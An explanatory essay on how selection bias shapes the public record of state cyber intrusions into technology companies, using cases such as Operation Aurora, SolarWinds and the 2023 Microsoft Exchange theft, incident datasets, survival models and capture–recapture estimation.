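# Selection bias in the public record of state intrusions into technology companies

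## What is the public record, and how does an intrusion enter it?

A state intrusion is unauthorised access to a company's computer systems by a government or people working for one. Technology companies attract such intrusions because they hold source code, product designs, customers' e-mail and, if they build AI, model weights, which are the learned numbers that make up a trained model. Anyone who copies the weights can run the model. Spies have every reason to keep an intrusion quiet, and victims often do too, whereas a criminal who encrypts a company's files for ransom has to announce it to collect the money. Outsiders learn about state intrusions from the public record, meaning all published accounts of them: company statements, regulatory filings, indictments, government advisories, journalism, leaks, and reports by security vendors, which are companies that sell security products,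 threat intelligence or incident investigation.

Security specialists describe an intrusion partly by its initial access vector, the method the intruder uses to first get in. One method is phishing, in which the intruder sends a message that tricks an employee into handing over a password or opening a harmful file. Another is exploiting a flaw in the company's software. Specialists also measure dwell time, the time between the intruder's first access and the victim's discovery of it. If an intruder first logs in on 1 March and the victim notices on 10 June, the dwell time is 101 days.

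People who plan a company's security want to know how often state intruders use each vector, how long they stay and which defences stop them. The public record can answer these questions only to the extent that published cases resemble unpublished ones. Selection bias is the error that results when the cases observed differ systematically from the cases that occurred. For example, a shopkeeper who studies only the shoplifters who get caught will overestimate how clumsy shoplifters are.

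### The steps from intrusion to public case

Before a researcher can count an intrusion, five things have to happen.

1. Somebody discovers it. This may be the victim's own staff, a security vendor or a government agency.
2. Investigators recognise it as the work of a state. Spies and criminals use many of the same tools, so a company may find an intruder, remove it and never learn who sent it.
3. Somebody discloses it. The law compels some disclosures, but others depend on the victim's willingness or on a leak.
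4. Somebody describes it in enough detail to be useful, with the vector, the dates and what the intruder took. Vendors write many of these descriptions, and they have commercial reasons to prefer some cases to others.
5. The keeper of a dataset finds the description and decides that it fits the dataset's rules.

The publication probability is the chance that an intrusion of a given kind gets through the first four steps and so becomes a usable public case. It is a product of conditional probabilities, where the upright bar means "given that":

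P(published) = P(discovered) × P(recognised | discovered) × P(disclosed | discovered, recognised) × P(described | discovered, recognised, disclosed)

Suppose, using invented figures, that victims or others discover 40% of state intrusions, investigators recognise 60% of those as a state's work, somebody discloses 30% of the recognised cases, and half of the disclosed cases come with a usable description. Of every 100 intrusions, 40 would be discovered, 24 recognised, about 7 disclosed and 3.6 described in usable form. If a dataset's keepers find and accept two thirds of the usable cases, the dataset would include 2.4 of every 100 intrusions.

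Because the factors multiply, success at one step cannot make up for losses at another. A law that forced companies to disclose every state intrusion they had recognised would raise the third factor from 0.3 to 1 and the product to 0.12, but 88 in 100 intrusions would still be missing from the public record. The steps can also happen in a different order. For example, a company may disclose an intrusion months before anyone names a state. The formula holds for any order, provided that each factor is conditional on the steps before it.

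### Why a small sample is not in itself biased

A record of four cases in 100 could still be informative, since pollsters learn about millions of voters from a sample of a thousand. But this works only if every voter has the same chance of being sampled, or if the pollsters at least know how the chances differ.

Suppose state intruders break into companies 1,000 times, half by phishing and half by exploiting a flaw in a firewall. If each intrusion has a 0.036 probability of being made public, the public record will hold about 18 cases of each kind. The estimated share of phishing is then the correct 50%, give or take about 8 percentage points due to chance.

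Now suppose that victims discover only one firewall intrusion in ten, because many firewalls run no security monitoring software, while everything else stays the same. The publication probability for these intrusions drops to 0.1 × 0.6 × 0.3 × 0.5 = 0.009. The record will hold 18 phishing cases and 4 or 5 firewall cases, and a reader who trusts the count will think that phishing accounts for 80% of state intrusions. In general, for any two kinds of intrusion A and B:

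observed ratio of A to B = true ratio of A to B × (publication probability of A ÷ publication probability of B)

In the example, the true ratio is 1 and the publication probabilities differ by a factor of 4, so the observed ratio is 4. Collecting ten times as many cases in the same way would reduce the chance error but not the factor of 4. To correct the count, a researcher needs to know the ratio of the two publication probabilities, and can't work it out from the published cases alone.

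### Operation Aurora

In 2009 and 2010 intruders broke into Google and many other companies in a campaign that the security vendor McAfee named Operation Aurora. Unusually, enough information has since come out to show how several of the victims entered the public record by different routes.

The intrusion became public on 12 January 2010, when Google published *A new approach to China* (2010), a blog post by its chief legal officer, David Drummond. Google had detected the intrusion in mid-December, after the intruders had stolen some of its intellectual property. Its investigators had found that at least twenty other large companies in finance, technology, media, chemicals and the internet business had been similarly targeted. Drummond named none of them, and called Google's decision to share the information with a broad audience an "unusual step".

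Adobe acknowledged the same day that it had been a target. By 15 January, Rackspace, Symantec and Juniper Networks had done so too, according to *Other Targets In Google Cyber Attack Surface* (Claburn, 2010). Journalists also got names from people other than the companies themselves. *Google China cyberattack part of vast espionage campaign, experts say*, a news article from the same week, cited congressional and industry sources in reporting that at least 34 companies had been targeted, including Yahoo, Northrop Grumman and Dow Chemical. Northrop declined to comment, and Dow and Yahoo did not respond to requests.

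Intel's case was less clear. According to Nextgov's *Intel reveals it's been hacked* (2010), the company's annual filing with the US securities regulator reported a "sophisticated incident" in January 2010, around the same time as Google's, and added that Intel might sometimes be unaware of an incident or its magnitude. Intel executives then told reporters that they had no evidence of a link to the Google attack, according to CRN's *Intel, Like Google, Victim Of 'Sophisticated' January Attack* (2010). A year later, eWeek's *HBGary E-mail Says DuPont Hit by China's Operation Aurora Attack* (2011) nevertheless listed Intel among Aurora's victims.

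Recognizing the attack as a state's work took longer than disclosing it. Google had written only that the attack originated from China. Two days later, Helft and Markoff (2010) reported in *In Rebuke of China, Focus Falls on Cybersecurity* that it was still unclear who was responsible. By March, US government and private specialists were describing a suspected Chinese government operation to The Washington Times (2010). WikiLeaks later published US diplomatic cables in which high-level Chinese sources said the Politburo Standing Committee, the top of China's leadership, had directed the attack. Chinese officials denied any government role. Ellis (2019), the security chief of Akamai, another target, recalled in *9 Years After* that nobody had wanted to be the first to call Aurora a state attack, because a mistake could follow a person for the rest of their career.

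Some victims entered the public record only because someone stole their investigators' e-mails. In early 2011 the activist group Anonymous stole the e-mails of HBGary, a security vendor, and posted them online. One HBGary engineer had written about reading Morgan Stanley's internal report on its Aurora intrusion, which the bank considered a closely guarded secret, according to *Morgan Stanley Hacked in China-Based Attacks That Hit Google* (Riley, 2011). In March the same e-mails identified DuPont as another victim. DuPont had learned of a second intrusion only when the FBI told it. eWeek reported that executives at the affected companies had feared questions from investors and regulators.

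The total number of victims remains uncertain. Riley quotes Christopher Day, of the security company Terremark, as saying that more than 200 were known. If that is right, the five companies that had acknowledged being targets in the first week were at most one in forty of the victims, and some of the five may not have been breached. All five were internet, software or networking firms, whereas the companies that other people named included a bank, two chemical makers and a defence contractor. A reader who counted only voluntary disclosures would have seen an attack on the technology industry. Five companies is a small sample, but the difference is consistent with technology firms detecting the intruders more often or being more willing to disclose them.

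Google's president of global affairs, Walker (2022), later remarked that the other companies either had not discovered the attacks or had not wanted to disclose them. Nobody outside those companies can tell which. These failures occur at different steps and call for different remedies, but they leave the same gap in the record.

The details also changed. In the first days the vendor iDefense named malicious PDF attachments as the likely vector, but it withdrew the claim after Microsoft acknowledged that the attackers had used a flaw in Internet Explorer. Kevin Mandia of the vendor Mandiant told Riley that the hackers had penetrated company networks over more than a year and had hit some companies repeatedly. That gives the length of the campaign but not the dwell time, which is how long the intruders went unnoticed at any one victim. Google had suggested that the motive was access to the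 e-mail accounts of Chinese human rights activists. Datamation's *China's Aurora Attack Was Really a Counterespionage Effort* relates that, years later, current and former US officials said the intruders had reached a database of US surveillance targets, apparently to find out which Chinese operatives were under watch. Those officials were anonymous and their account may be wrong, but if it is right, a researcher would classify the best-known case in the record differently.

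### The research datasets

Researchers who want to count cases usually start from a dataset someone else compiled. The European Repository of Cyber Incidents (EuRepoC) sets out its rules in its *Methodology*. The Dyadic Cyber Incident and Dispute dataset (DCID) covers pairs of states. Two of its creators, Valeriano and Maness, explain it in their 2018 article *How We Stopped Worrying about Cyber Doom and Started Collecting Data*, and the team described a larger version for the Modern War Institute at West Point. Two American think tanks keep the other main lists. The Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS) publishes *Significant Cyber Incidents*, and the Council on Foreign Relations publishes the *Cyber Operations Tracker*. Some of the dataset sizes below come from Riedl and Runge (2025), who compared several datasets in *Cyber Threats and Crisis Early Warning*.

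| Dataset | What its keepers include | Size |
|---|---|---|
| EuRepoC | Publicly reported breaches with a political dimension; since February 2023 also any breach of critical infrastructure | 3,414 incidents from 2000 to May 2025 |
| DCID | Government actions against a rival state, including its critical companies | 433 incidents, 2000–2020 |
| CSIS | Attacks on government agencies, defence and high-tech companies; economic crimes with losses above $1 million | Running list since 2006 |
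| Council on Foreign Relations | Incidents with a suspected state sponsor | 917 incidents from 2005 to May 2025 |

EuRepoC acknowledges that it leaves out a potentially large number of incidents that nobody detected or disclosed. It also deliberately omits many criminal attacks on commercial companies, so a state intrusion that investigators mistook for crime can be left out even after full disclosure. Its codebook, EuRepoC (2023), excludes foiled attacks unless the intruder got into the network at some point.

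DCID has stricter criteria. It requires two verifiable sources that blame a state, and its researchers wait at least a calendar year before coding an incident. Aurora's first week shows why that wait is sensible. The dataset covers only incidents between rival states, so it excludes a Chinese intrusion into a company in a country that is not China's rival, however good the evidence.

Valeriano and Maness concede that this is a selection from a larger set of cases, but they reject the common image of a mostly hidden iceberg. At some point, they argue, the iceberg flips over and the visible cases become a representative sample. Part of this is reasonable, because a government that wants to coerce another has to make itself felt, so successful coercion is hard to miss. They also prefer a broad, incomplete collection to conclusions drawn from one famous attack.

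The argument does not apply to spying, which succeeds best when nobody notices, and espionage makes up 61% of the incidents in DCID's later version. Waiting a year helps with cases that are slow to surface, but not with those that never do. The article offers no evidence that the two kinds of case are alike, and the political scientist Harry Oppenheimer has since disputed the assumption that they are.

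The CSIS timeline has the loosest rule for inclusion. An older edition, CSIS's *Significant Cyber Incidents Since 2006*, states that "significance is in the eye of the beholder". The timeline's entries for September 2026 range from a phishing campaign in which China-linked hackers impersonated an Anthropic employee to a leak of e-mail addresses from a Tokyo metro loyalty scheme. One entry in CSIS's *Significant Cyber Events* (2025) is a statistic rather than an incident, a 150% rise in Chinese espionage operations during 2024. The list is useful for finding cases but not for counting state intrusions.

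The Council on Foreign Relations gives the fullest account of the gaps in its own data. Its staff work mainly from English-language material, so they over-report victims in English-speaking countries. Intelligence agencies and security vendors probably know the most but may withhold it to protect national security or trade secrets. Facts also emerge late. After the 2015 attack on the French broadcaster TV5 Monde, a jihadist group seemed responsible, and months passed before evidence surfaced that French intelligence suspected Russia instead. The compilers think other states have probably posed as independent hackers without being identified.

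Valeriano and Maness object that the tracker mixes suspicion with proof. In the 2018 edition, they found the "affiliation" column blank or hedged for 74% of incidents, which they took as doubt about whether a state was responsible. They may overstate the problem, since Riedl and Runge describe that column as naming the hacking group, with a separate column for the sponsoring state. Still, a standard of proof strict enough to keep out false state cases also excludes some true ones.

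A researcher also cannot simply pool the datasets and treat agreement among them as confirmation. The Council's compilers drew on the CSIS list and on a logbook kept by the vendor Kaspersky, so the same published account can appear several times. Coders who work separately sometimes disagree. Riedl and Runge looked at an attack on India's power grid in November 2020. EuRepoC listed the actor as unknown, while the University of Maryland's Cyber Events Database, a broader collection consisting mostly of crimes, listed a Chinese group.

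What the Maryland database records also depends heavily on where its compilers look. Until 2025 its staff gathered reports from a chosen list of outlets, and the United States accounted for 48.8% of recorded events. They then added a service that monitors news in more than 65 languages, and the American share was 36.9% for events from 2025 onward. Harry, Entrikin and Lucyshyn, in *The University of Maryland's Cyber Events Database 2.0*, attribute the drop to better coverage of the rest of the world. The two figures cover different years, so some of the drop could reflect a real change in where events occurred. But the share fell by 12 percentage points just as the search widened, which suggests that many of the missing cases had already been public in languages and outlets that the earlier search did not reach.

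## What can be known about intrusions nobody has discovered?

Researchers can study undiscovered intrusions indirectly, by examining how long known ones took to surface and asking what the slow cases imply about those that never did. *How the process of discovering cyberattacks biases our understanding of cybersecurity* (Oppenheimer 2024) applies this idea to attacks on and by governments. Earlier researchers had either ignored the attacks missing from the record or, like Valeriano and Maness, treated the reported ones as representative.

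### The delay between attack and report

Oppenheimer began with existing datasets of attacks by or against the governments of the Five Eyes, an intelligence alliance of Australia, Canada, New Zealand, the United Kingdom and the United States. The study added the date of each attack, the date the media first reported it, and details of the attacker and the technique. The gap between the two dates combines the time taken for discovery, recognition and disclosure. A four-year delay may mean that the victim took four years to notice the attack, or that it noticed within a week and kept quiet.

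The study analyses these delays with survival models, which medical researchers use to estimate how long patients live after a diagnosis. For cyberattacks, the event that ends the wait is the first press report. The key quantity is the hazard, the rate at which attacks that have stayed secret so far become public. If the hazard is a constant h per year, the share of attacks still secret after t years is

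S(t) = e^(−ht)

A higher hazard means a shorter wait, so a researcher who has the delays for many attacks can estimate whether the hazard is higher for some kinds of attack than for others.

Oppenheimer found that the delay depended on whether the attacker was a state and on what the attack did. Security specialists distinguish attacks on confidentiality, which copy information, from attacks on integrity, which alter it, and attacks on availability, which stop people from using it. A company notices at once when attackers knock its website offline, and activists may boast about doing it. Copying e-mail is easier to miss because everything keeps working. Oppenheimer argues that the attacks missing from the public record probably resemble the reported ones that took longest to surface, so they are least likely to be the work of non-state actors or to target availability. State intruders in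 technology companies mostly want to copy information, so on this argument their intrusions are among the most likely to be missing.

Differences in how long intrusions take to become public can badly distort a count. Suppose, with invented figures, that attackers carry out 1,000 disruptive attacks and 1,000 data thefts in the same year. The median delay before disclosure is six months for disruption and three years for theft, and for each kind, the chance that a still-secret intrusion becomes public stays constant over time. Five years later, about 999 of the disruptive attacks will be public, but only 685 of the thefts. A reader who took the record as complete would think disruption was about 46% more common than theft.

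The study also bears on a debate in political science about state restraint. If the missing attacks are mostly state operations, scholars who see few serious attacks by states and infer that governments are holding back may partly be mistaking secrecy for restraint. Oppenheimer concludes that there is significant doubt that researchers have measured restraint accurately.

### From found cases to unfound ones

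The argument extrapolates from attacks that were discovered late to attacks that were never discovered. This is a reasonable first guess, because whatever delays discovery, such as a careful intruder or poor record-keeping by the victim, usually also makes discovery less likely. It is better than assuming that undiscovered attacks resemble the average reported one.

It can't, however, tell anyone how many attacks are missing. Let q be the share of attacks that ever become public. Among those, let F(T) be the share that do so within T years, and f(t) the density of delays around t. If a researcher examines attacks from a single year T years later, the delays in the dataset have the density

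q × f(t) ÷ (q × F(T)) = f(t) ÷ F(T)

If q is the share of attacks that are ever reported, it cancels out of the distribution of delays among reported attacks. The same 100 reported attacks, with the same delays, could equally come from a total of 110 attacks or 10,000. Estimating the total from the delays therefore requires an assumption about q that can't be confirmed from the reported attacks.

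The delays before attacks become public will also look too short, because a dataset of reported attacks leaves out those not yet public, a problem called truncation. Researchers in a medical study can allow for patients who are still alive because they know about them. In the invented example, the true median delay for thefts was three years, but the median among the 685 thefts public after five years would be about 1.8 years. Statisticians can correct for truncation if they know the general shape of the distribution of delays, but only for attacks that will eventually become public.

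Intrusions that are never found may also differ in kind from those found late. Every intrusion found late came to light because the intruder made a mistake, a log survived, or an insider leaked a document. The intrusions that stay hidden may be the ones where none of those things could happen. For example, an intruder who works only on a firewall that keeps no useful logs may leave nothing to find, even ten years later.

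Extrapolating from governments to companies adds uncertainty, because Five Eyes governments have intelligence agencies that watch foreign hackers, while a company may have only its own staff and a security vendor. Companies also face different disclosure laws and have customers and shareholders to worry about. According to UNSW BusinessThink's *Data breach reporting crisis*, research on US data breaches found that the time between an attack and the company's report of it lengthened significantly after 2017. That research covered data breaches in general rather than state intrusions, but it shows that delays can change within a few years. A hazard estimated from one period or type of victim may therefore not apply to another.

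Oppenheimer's ordering probably applies to companies too, because theft is harder to notice than disruption whoever the victim is, but the delays may be longer or shorter for them.

### How much depends on one alert victim

Two of the best-documented campaigns of recent years came to light because a single victim noticed something that the others had missed.

In 2020 Russia's foreign intelligence service hid malicious code in updates to Orion, a network management program made by the American company SolarWinds. About 18,000 customers installed an affected update. The White House later said the intruders went on to compromise nine federal agencies and about 100 companies. The tainted updates went out from March, but the campaign became public only in December, after the security vendor FireEye investigated a break-in to its own network. FireEye's staff had noticed that someone had registered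 a second phone to an employee's account, and they traced the break-in to Orion.

FireEye's business was investigating intrusions, so it was better placed than most victims to discover this one. Others had come close to discovering the campaign. Wired reported in 2023 that the US Justice Department noticed strange traffic from a server running Orion in May 2020 and brought in outside investigators, but they did not work out that SolarWinds had been distributing the malicious code. If the intruders had not broken into FireEye, the campaign might have stayed secret for much longer.

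The second case is a theft of e-mail from Microsoft's cloud service in May and June 2023. The fullest account is the *Review of the Summer 2023 Microsoft Exchange Online Intrusion* (2024) by the Cyber Safety Review Board, a US board of government and industry experts. A group linked to the Chinese government had obtained a cryptographic key that Microsoft used to sign login tokens, the digital passes a mail server checks before letting a user in. A flaw in Microsoft's software let the group use the key to forge tokens for essentially any mailbox on the service.

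The US State Department, not Microsoft, detected this intrusion. It was able to because it had paid for a more expensive licence that included a log of each time somebody opened items in a mailbox. The department's security staff had written their own rule, named Big Yellow Taxi, to search the log for unusual access. On 16 June the rule produced several alerts. It had given false alarms before, and the activity could have been normal, but the staff investigated and called Microsoft.

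According to the Cyber Safety Review Board, few if any of the other victims had bought the same logging. Buying it would not have been enough on its own, since few organisations analysed this very large log in detail. The Commerce Department, another victim, turned on the extra logging after Microsoft warned it, but could not see what the intruders had already done because Microsoft had never collected the earlier records. British victims had the same problem.

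Once Microsoft knew which key the intruders held, it could look for other victims. After it revoked the key, any token signed with it had to be a forgery, and Microsoft could search its own systems for every use. One customer's alert thus led it to identify 22 organisations and 503 personal accounts, which were nearly all the victims.

Microsoft never found out how the group got the key. It suspected a link to an intrusion by the same group in 2021 but had no direct evidence. Because the group had the key, investigators can infer a theft that they never discovered. Undiscovered intrusions rarely leave such a clear sign. The intruders were also experienced. Google linked at least one entity tied to the group to the people behind Operation Aurora, which took place fourteen years earlier.

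Both cases suggest that the number of victims matters a great deal. Suppose that each victim of a campaign independently has a small chance p of discovering it. The chance that at least one of n victims does so is

P(campaign discovered) = 1 − (1 − p)^n

If each victim independently has a 1% chance of discovering the intrusion, a campaign with 100 victims has a 63% chance of discovery, one with 22 victims has a 20% chance, and an intrusion into a single company has a 1% chance. In practice the chances are not fully independent, since victims often use the same products and have the same blind spots. Even so, large campaigns should be over-represented in the public record and intrusions into a single company under-represented. The intruders may know this. Microsoft told the Board that the group appeared to choose its targets selectively, weighing the information it wanted against the risk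 of detection.

Discoveries also cluster on particular machines. In March 2014 the vendor Kaspersky examined a computer at a research institute in the Middle East and found malware from six groups, most of them believed to work for governments. The examination might have raised the count of known intrusions at the institute from zero to at least six, even though the number of intruders had not changed.

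### Records from the attackers' side

Attackers usually know whom they have broken into, even when the victims do not. When an attacker's files leak, researchers can compare them with what was already public. The largest such leaks came from Edward Snowden, a former contractor for the US National Security Agency (NSA), who gave secret documents to journalists in 2013.

One document, a classified budget, showed that US intelligence services carried out 231 offensive cyber-operations in 2011, according to a Washington Post article reprinted in The Japan Times (2013). Most of the operations targeted Iran, Russia, China and North Korea, according to *US conducted 231 'offensive cyberoperations'* (2013). The budget also described GENIE, a $652 million project that placed hidden software on tens of thousands of machines every year.

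Before the budget was reported, the best-known American operation was Stuxnet, the US-Israeli sabotage of Iran's uranium enrichment. Evidence of it had emerged in 2010 because of a technical error, as The Hindu recalled in its report on the budget. The true number of American operations in a single year was 231, but someone counting the publicly known ones in 2012 would have found one famous case and perhaps a handful of suspected ones, and might well have concluded that the United States was showing restraint.

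The comparison is rough because the 231 operations are not a count of spying. The Post explained that officials used "offensive" for operations meant to manipulate, disrupt or destroy data or computers. The figure also does not show how many companies were among the targets. However, it shows that hundreds of a state's operations can stay out of the public record, including some meant to affect their targets.

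*N.S.A. Breached Chinese Servers Seen as Security Threat* (Sanger and Perloth, 2014) drew on other leaked documents to report that the NSA had broken into servers at the headquarters of Huawei, the Chinese maker of telecommunications equipment. The agency wanted evidence of links between Huawei and the Chinese army, and a way to spy through Huawei's products in other countries. It had begun in early 2009 and obtained client lists, source code and an e-mail archive that included the company president's messages, according to Der Spiegel's account of the files, summarised in Inquirer's *NSA targeted Chinese tech giant Huawei*. Before these reports, the public debate had been about whether China might spy through Huawei's equipment. Three months earlier Der Spiegel had published an NSA catalogue that included tools for use against Huawei's products, but the intrusion into the company itself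 took about five years to become public.

The second company was Gemalto, the world's largest maker of SIM cards, the chips that identify a phone to its network. British and American spies had broken into Gemalto's network to steal the encryption keys that protect calls, according to leaked documents that The Intercept (2015) published. The documents came from GCHQ, the NSA's British counterpart, and dated from 2010 and 2011. GCHQ wrote on one slide that it believed it had the company's "entire network". When journalists called, Gemalto's security team looked for traces of the intrusion and found none.

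Six days later the company gave a different account. Gemalto (2015) said it had detected two sophisticated intrusions in June and July 2010, one by someone spying on a French office network and one involving fake e-mails to a customer. It had told the customer and the authorities about the e-mails but could not identify the attackers. It now thought they might have been the NSA and GCHQ. If so, Gemalto had completed the first step into the public record, detection, in 2010, but not the second and third, recognition and disclosure. The case became public only through the leak.

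Another possibility is that Gemalto noticed two attacks and missed others. The company said it had found no breach beyond its office networks. Security specialists objected that a company can't rule out a deeper breach by asking its staff which attacks they remember detecting. Christopher Soghoian of the American Civil Liberties Union said in The Intercept's *Gemalto Doesn't Know What It Doesn't Know* (2015) that such a review would not reveal successful attacks by states. His objection applies to any victim's claim about how far an intruder got.

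Leaked files contain errors. Gemalto pointed out that it had never sold SIM cards to four of the twelve phone operators listed in the documents, and had no card-programming centres in three of the countries where GCHQ listed them. It also noted that only 38 of the 1,719 key exchanges in one table came from SIM suppliers. Spies can be wrong about their targets, and someone writing an internal slide may want to impress superiors. Gemalto also had a motive to dispute the files, because it had customers and investors to reassure.

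In 2017 an unidentified group called the Shadow Brokers published hacking tools stolen from the NSA, including scripts that NSA operators ran on machines they had hacked, to check whether another country's hackers were already there. Researchers at CrySyS Lab in Budapest and the security firm Ukatemi studied the scripts. They concluded that in 2013 the NSA was tracking at least 45 state operations, labelled from Sig1 upwards, according to The Intercept's *Leaked Files Show How the NSA Tracks Other Countries’ Hackers* (2018).

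The researchers tried to match each label to publicly known malware. They definitely matched only a handful and had plausible guesses about many others. Some of the rest may have been operations that no outside researcher had seen. That is hard to establish because the NSA used only two to five telltale signs for each group, which gives outsiders little to match.

The order of the labels helps date when the NSA began looking for some of these tools. Sig25 appears to be Dark Hotel, a group thought to come from South Korea. The NSA seems to have been tracking some of its tools in 2011, about three years before Kaspersky exposed the group in 2014. The researchers took Sig16 to be Flame, a spying program that Kaspersky discovered in 2012. Since the NSA numbered its labels in sequence, it would have been looking for Flame before Dark Hotel, and so probably before Flame was public.

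The NSA's list was also incomplete. The team that wrote it began with Chinese and Russian groups and found other countries' hackers partly by searching machines that the NSA had broken into. A group that avoided those machines could escape detection by both the NSA and the security vendors.

The most recent of these leaks came from China in February 2024, when somebody posted on GitHub several hundred internal files from i-SOON, a company that hacked for Chinese police and intelligence agencies. The Washington Post reported that one spreadsheet listed 80 foreign targets that i-SOON's hackers appeared to have breached, including the South Korean phone company LG U Plus. Security vendors already knew some of i-SOON's activity under invented group names such as RedHotel and Poison Carp. The newsletter Natto Thoughts had also written about the company four months before the leak, after finding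 its name in a Chinese lawsuit. The leak tied the groups to one contractor and added names of victims.

The public record therefore seems to cover groups better than individual intrusions. Before any leak, vendors had encountered Dark Hotel and some of i-SOON's hackers, but outsiders had heard nothing about the operations against Huawei or Gemalto. A vendor can list a group after catching it once, and by then the group may have carried out hundreds of intrusions.

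The famous stories can't give a reliable estimate of the share of intrusions that become public, because journalists with thousands of leaked pages choose what is new and rarely report an intrusion that was already known. The stories on Huawei and Gemalto show that large gaps in the record exist, but not how common they are. Complete lists, such as the NSA's labels or i-SOON's spreadsheet, are more useful because the people who compiled them did not choose entries by what the public knew. If a researcher found that 8 of i-SOON's 80 targets had already been reported as victims of the same hackers, that would suggest that the public record had captured about 10% of that company's successful intrusions, but the share for Russian spies could be quite different.

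### Estimating a total from overlapping lists

The calculation in the last example is a simple form of capture–recapture estimation, which biologists use to count animals. A biologist catches some of the fish in a pond, marks them and puts them back, then makes a second catch. If two thirds of the second catch have marks, the first catch probably contained about two thirds of the pond's fish.

Lists of intrusions can take the place of the catches. Suppose that one list has 40 cases, another has 30, and 20 cases are on both. The first list contains 20 of the second list's 30 cases, or two thirds. If it contains two thirds of all cases, the total is 60. In general:

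estimated total = cases on list A × cases on list B ÷ cases on both

The estimated total is 40 × 30 ÷ 20 = 60 cases. The two lists together contain 40 + 30 − 20 = 50 different cases, so an estimated 10 are on neither.

The method works only if being on one list makes a case neither more nor less likely to be on the other. Published lists of intrusions often break this condition because their compilers copy from one another. Suppose list B's compilers read list A and add 10 cases they had missed. List B now has 40 cases and the overlap is 30, so the estimate falls to 40 × 40 ÷ 30, or about 53. If they copy everything on list A, list B has 50 cases, the overlap is 40, and the estimate is exactly 50, which is the number of cases already listed. The estimate no longer includes the 10 missing cases, even though nobody has found them.

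Copying can be hard to spot. The Japan Times, The Hindu and suburban Chicago's Daily Herald, in *Documents offer glimpse of U.S. cyber black ops*, all took the figure of 231 operations from The Washington Post. Two datasets built from different newspapers would then share a disclosure that came from a single article. This copying increases the overlap between datasets, which makes an estimate based on that overlap too low. An estimate from the Council on Foreign Relations' tracker and the CSIS list would have the same problem, because the tracker uses the list as a source.

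Missed matches between lists have the opposite effect and make the estimate too high. Vendors, governments and journalists use different names for the same hackers, and many reports do not name the victim. If a researcher in the original example fails to recognise 5 of the 20 shared cases, the overlap shrinks to 15 and the estimate rises to 80. The estimate is also too high when a case on one list is less likely to appear on the other, as might happen if two vendors reported only on their own customers.

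A more serious difficulty is that some intrusions are hard for everyone to find. In an invented example where no list copies from another, each list includes 80% of the 50 noisy intrusions but only 10% of the 100 quiet ones.

| Kind of intrusion | True number | On list A | On list B | On both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Noisy | 50 | 40 | 40 | 32 |
| Quiet | 100 | 10 | 10 | 1 |
| Total | 150 | 50 | 50 | 33 |

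The formula gives 50 × 50 ÷ 33, or about 76, which is roughly half the true total. Nearly all the cases on both lists are noisy ones, and this makes the lists look more complete than they are. A researcher who could tell noisy cases from quiet ones could estimate each kind separately, but the estimate for quiet cases would depend on a single shared case.

If neither list can include a certain kind of intrusion, the estimate leaves out that kind entirely. Adding 1,000 intrusions that left no trace would raise the true total in the table to 1,150, but it would not change the counts for the two lists or their overlap, so the estimate would still be 76. Some real intrusions may be almost this hard to detect, such as those on firewalls and similar devices that security software does not monitor. Spies have used the malware BRICKSTORM to keep long-term access to such devices.

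Adding lists helps only in part. With three lists, A, B and C, a researcher can sort the recorded cases into seven groups, such as those on A only or those on A and B but not C. These counts show whether two lists share more cases than chance would produce, and the researcher can adjust for it. The eighth group, the cases on no list, is still unobserved, and any estimate of its size still depends on an assumption about how all three lists are related.

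A list leaked from an attacker is useful as a second list because it does not depend on the victim noticing anything. It can include intrusions that no vendor or victim could have found, but only those by the attacker whose files leaked. For published lists, copying and hard-to-find cases both lower the estimate, so the result is best read as a minimum, provided the matching is accurate and the lists do not avoid each other's cases. Estimating how many intrusions lie above that minimum requires judgement, such as the expert testimony that the research organisation RAND gathered for its work on protecting model weights.

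## Which discovered intrusions do companies keep secret?

A company that discovers an intrusion is usually the first to decide whether to make it public. The available evidence suggests that companies are most likely to stay silent when the damage is serious and hard for outsiders to notice. Companies also have more legal freedom to stay silent about stolen code or research, which state intruders often take, than about stolen personal data.

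### Reasons for silence and reasons to speak

Announcing an intrusion can cost a company money, because investors may sell its shares, customers may leave, and both may sue. The accounting researchers Eli Amir, Shai Levi and Tsafrir Livne note in *Do Firms Under-Report Information on Cyber-Attacks?* (CLS Blue Sky Blog, 2018) that companies usually explain their silence by calling an attack immaterial, meaning too minor to matter to investors. The researchers suspect that companies are really trying to avoid lawsuits, which follow disclosure almost automatically.

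Companies sometimes have good reasons to keep an intrusion secret. Announcing it may prompt the intruder to destroy evidence or move to a part of the network that nobody is watching. It may also attract other attackers if the company has not yet fixed the flaw that let the intruder in. Police and intelligence agencies sometimes ask companies to delay disclosure.

A company may disclose an intrusion because the law requires it, because customers need to protect themselves, or because it expects the news to leak and would rather announce it first. Blaming a foreign government can also make a breach look less like negligence, which gives companies some extra reason to disclose state intrusions. But this reason applies only if investigators have identified a state as the attacker, and a company that plans to say nothing has little reason to pay them to do so.

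### What companies have to report

American states began passing breach notification laws in 2002, starting with California. These laws require an organisation to tell people when their private data has been exposed. *On Gaps in Enterprise Cyber Attack Reporting* (Hajizada and Moore, 2023) points out that several public databases concentrate on data breaches because those are the attacks that organisations must disclose by law. The notification laws usually cover the copying of a customer list but may not cover the copying of a firewall's source code.

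Uneven disclosure biases the public record just as uneven detection does. If companies disclosed 80% of state thefts of personal data but only 20% of thefts of source code, a reader who relied on the public count would overestimate states' interest in personal data relative to source code by a factor of four.

Newer American rules cover more than personal data, but most of them send reports to officials and not to the public.

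| Rule | Status in December 2026 | Does theft of code or model weights count? | Do reports become public? |
|---|---|---|---|
| State breach notification laws | In force | Only if personal data goes too | Often |
| Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) incident rule | In force, under review | Yes, if material to investors | Yes |
| Cyber Incident Reporting for Critical Infrastructure Act (CIRCIA) | Final rule awaiting White House approval | Probably, if the loss is substantial | No, only anonymised statistics |
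| California's SB 53 | In force since January 2026 | Weights only, and only if death or injury results | No, only anonymised summaries |
| New York's RAISE Act | Takes effect in January 2027 | As in California | No, only anonymised summaries |

In 2023 the SEC, which regulates US financial markets, adopted a rule that requires a listed company to publish a filing within four business days of deciding that a cybersecurity incident is material. The filing must describe the incident's nature, scope and timing and its likely effect on the business. It need not name the attacker or give technical details that would hamper the response, so researchers may not learn from it how the attackers got in or who they were. The company itself judges whether an incident is material, and the deadline runs from that judgement, not from the discovery. Privately held companies are exempt.

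The US Attorney General can delay a filing by telling the SEC in writing that publication would pose a substantial risk to national security or public safety. The first delay lasts up to 30 days. The Attorney General can extend it by another 30 and, in extraordinary national security cases, by 60 more.

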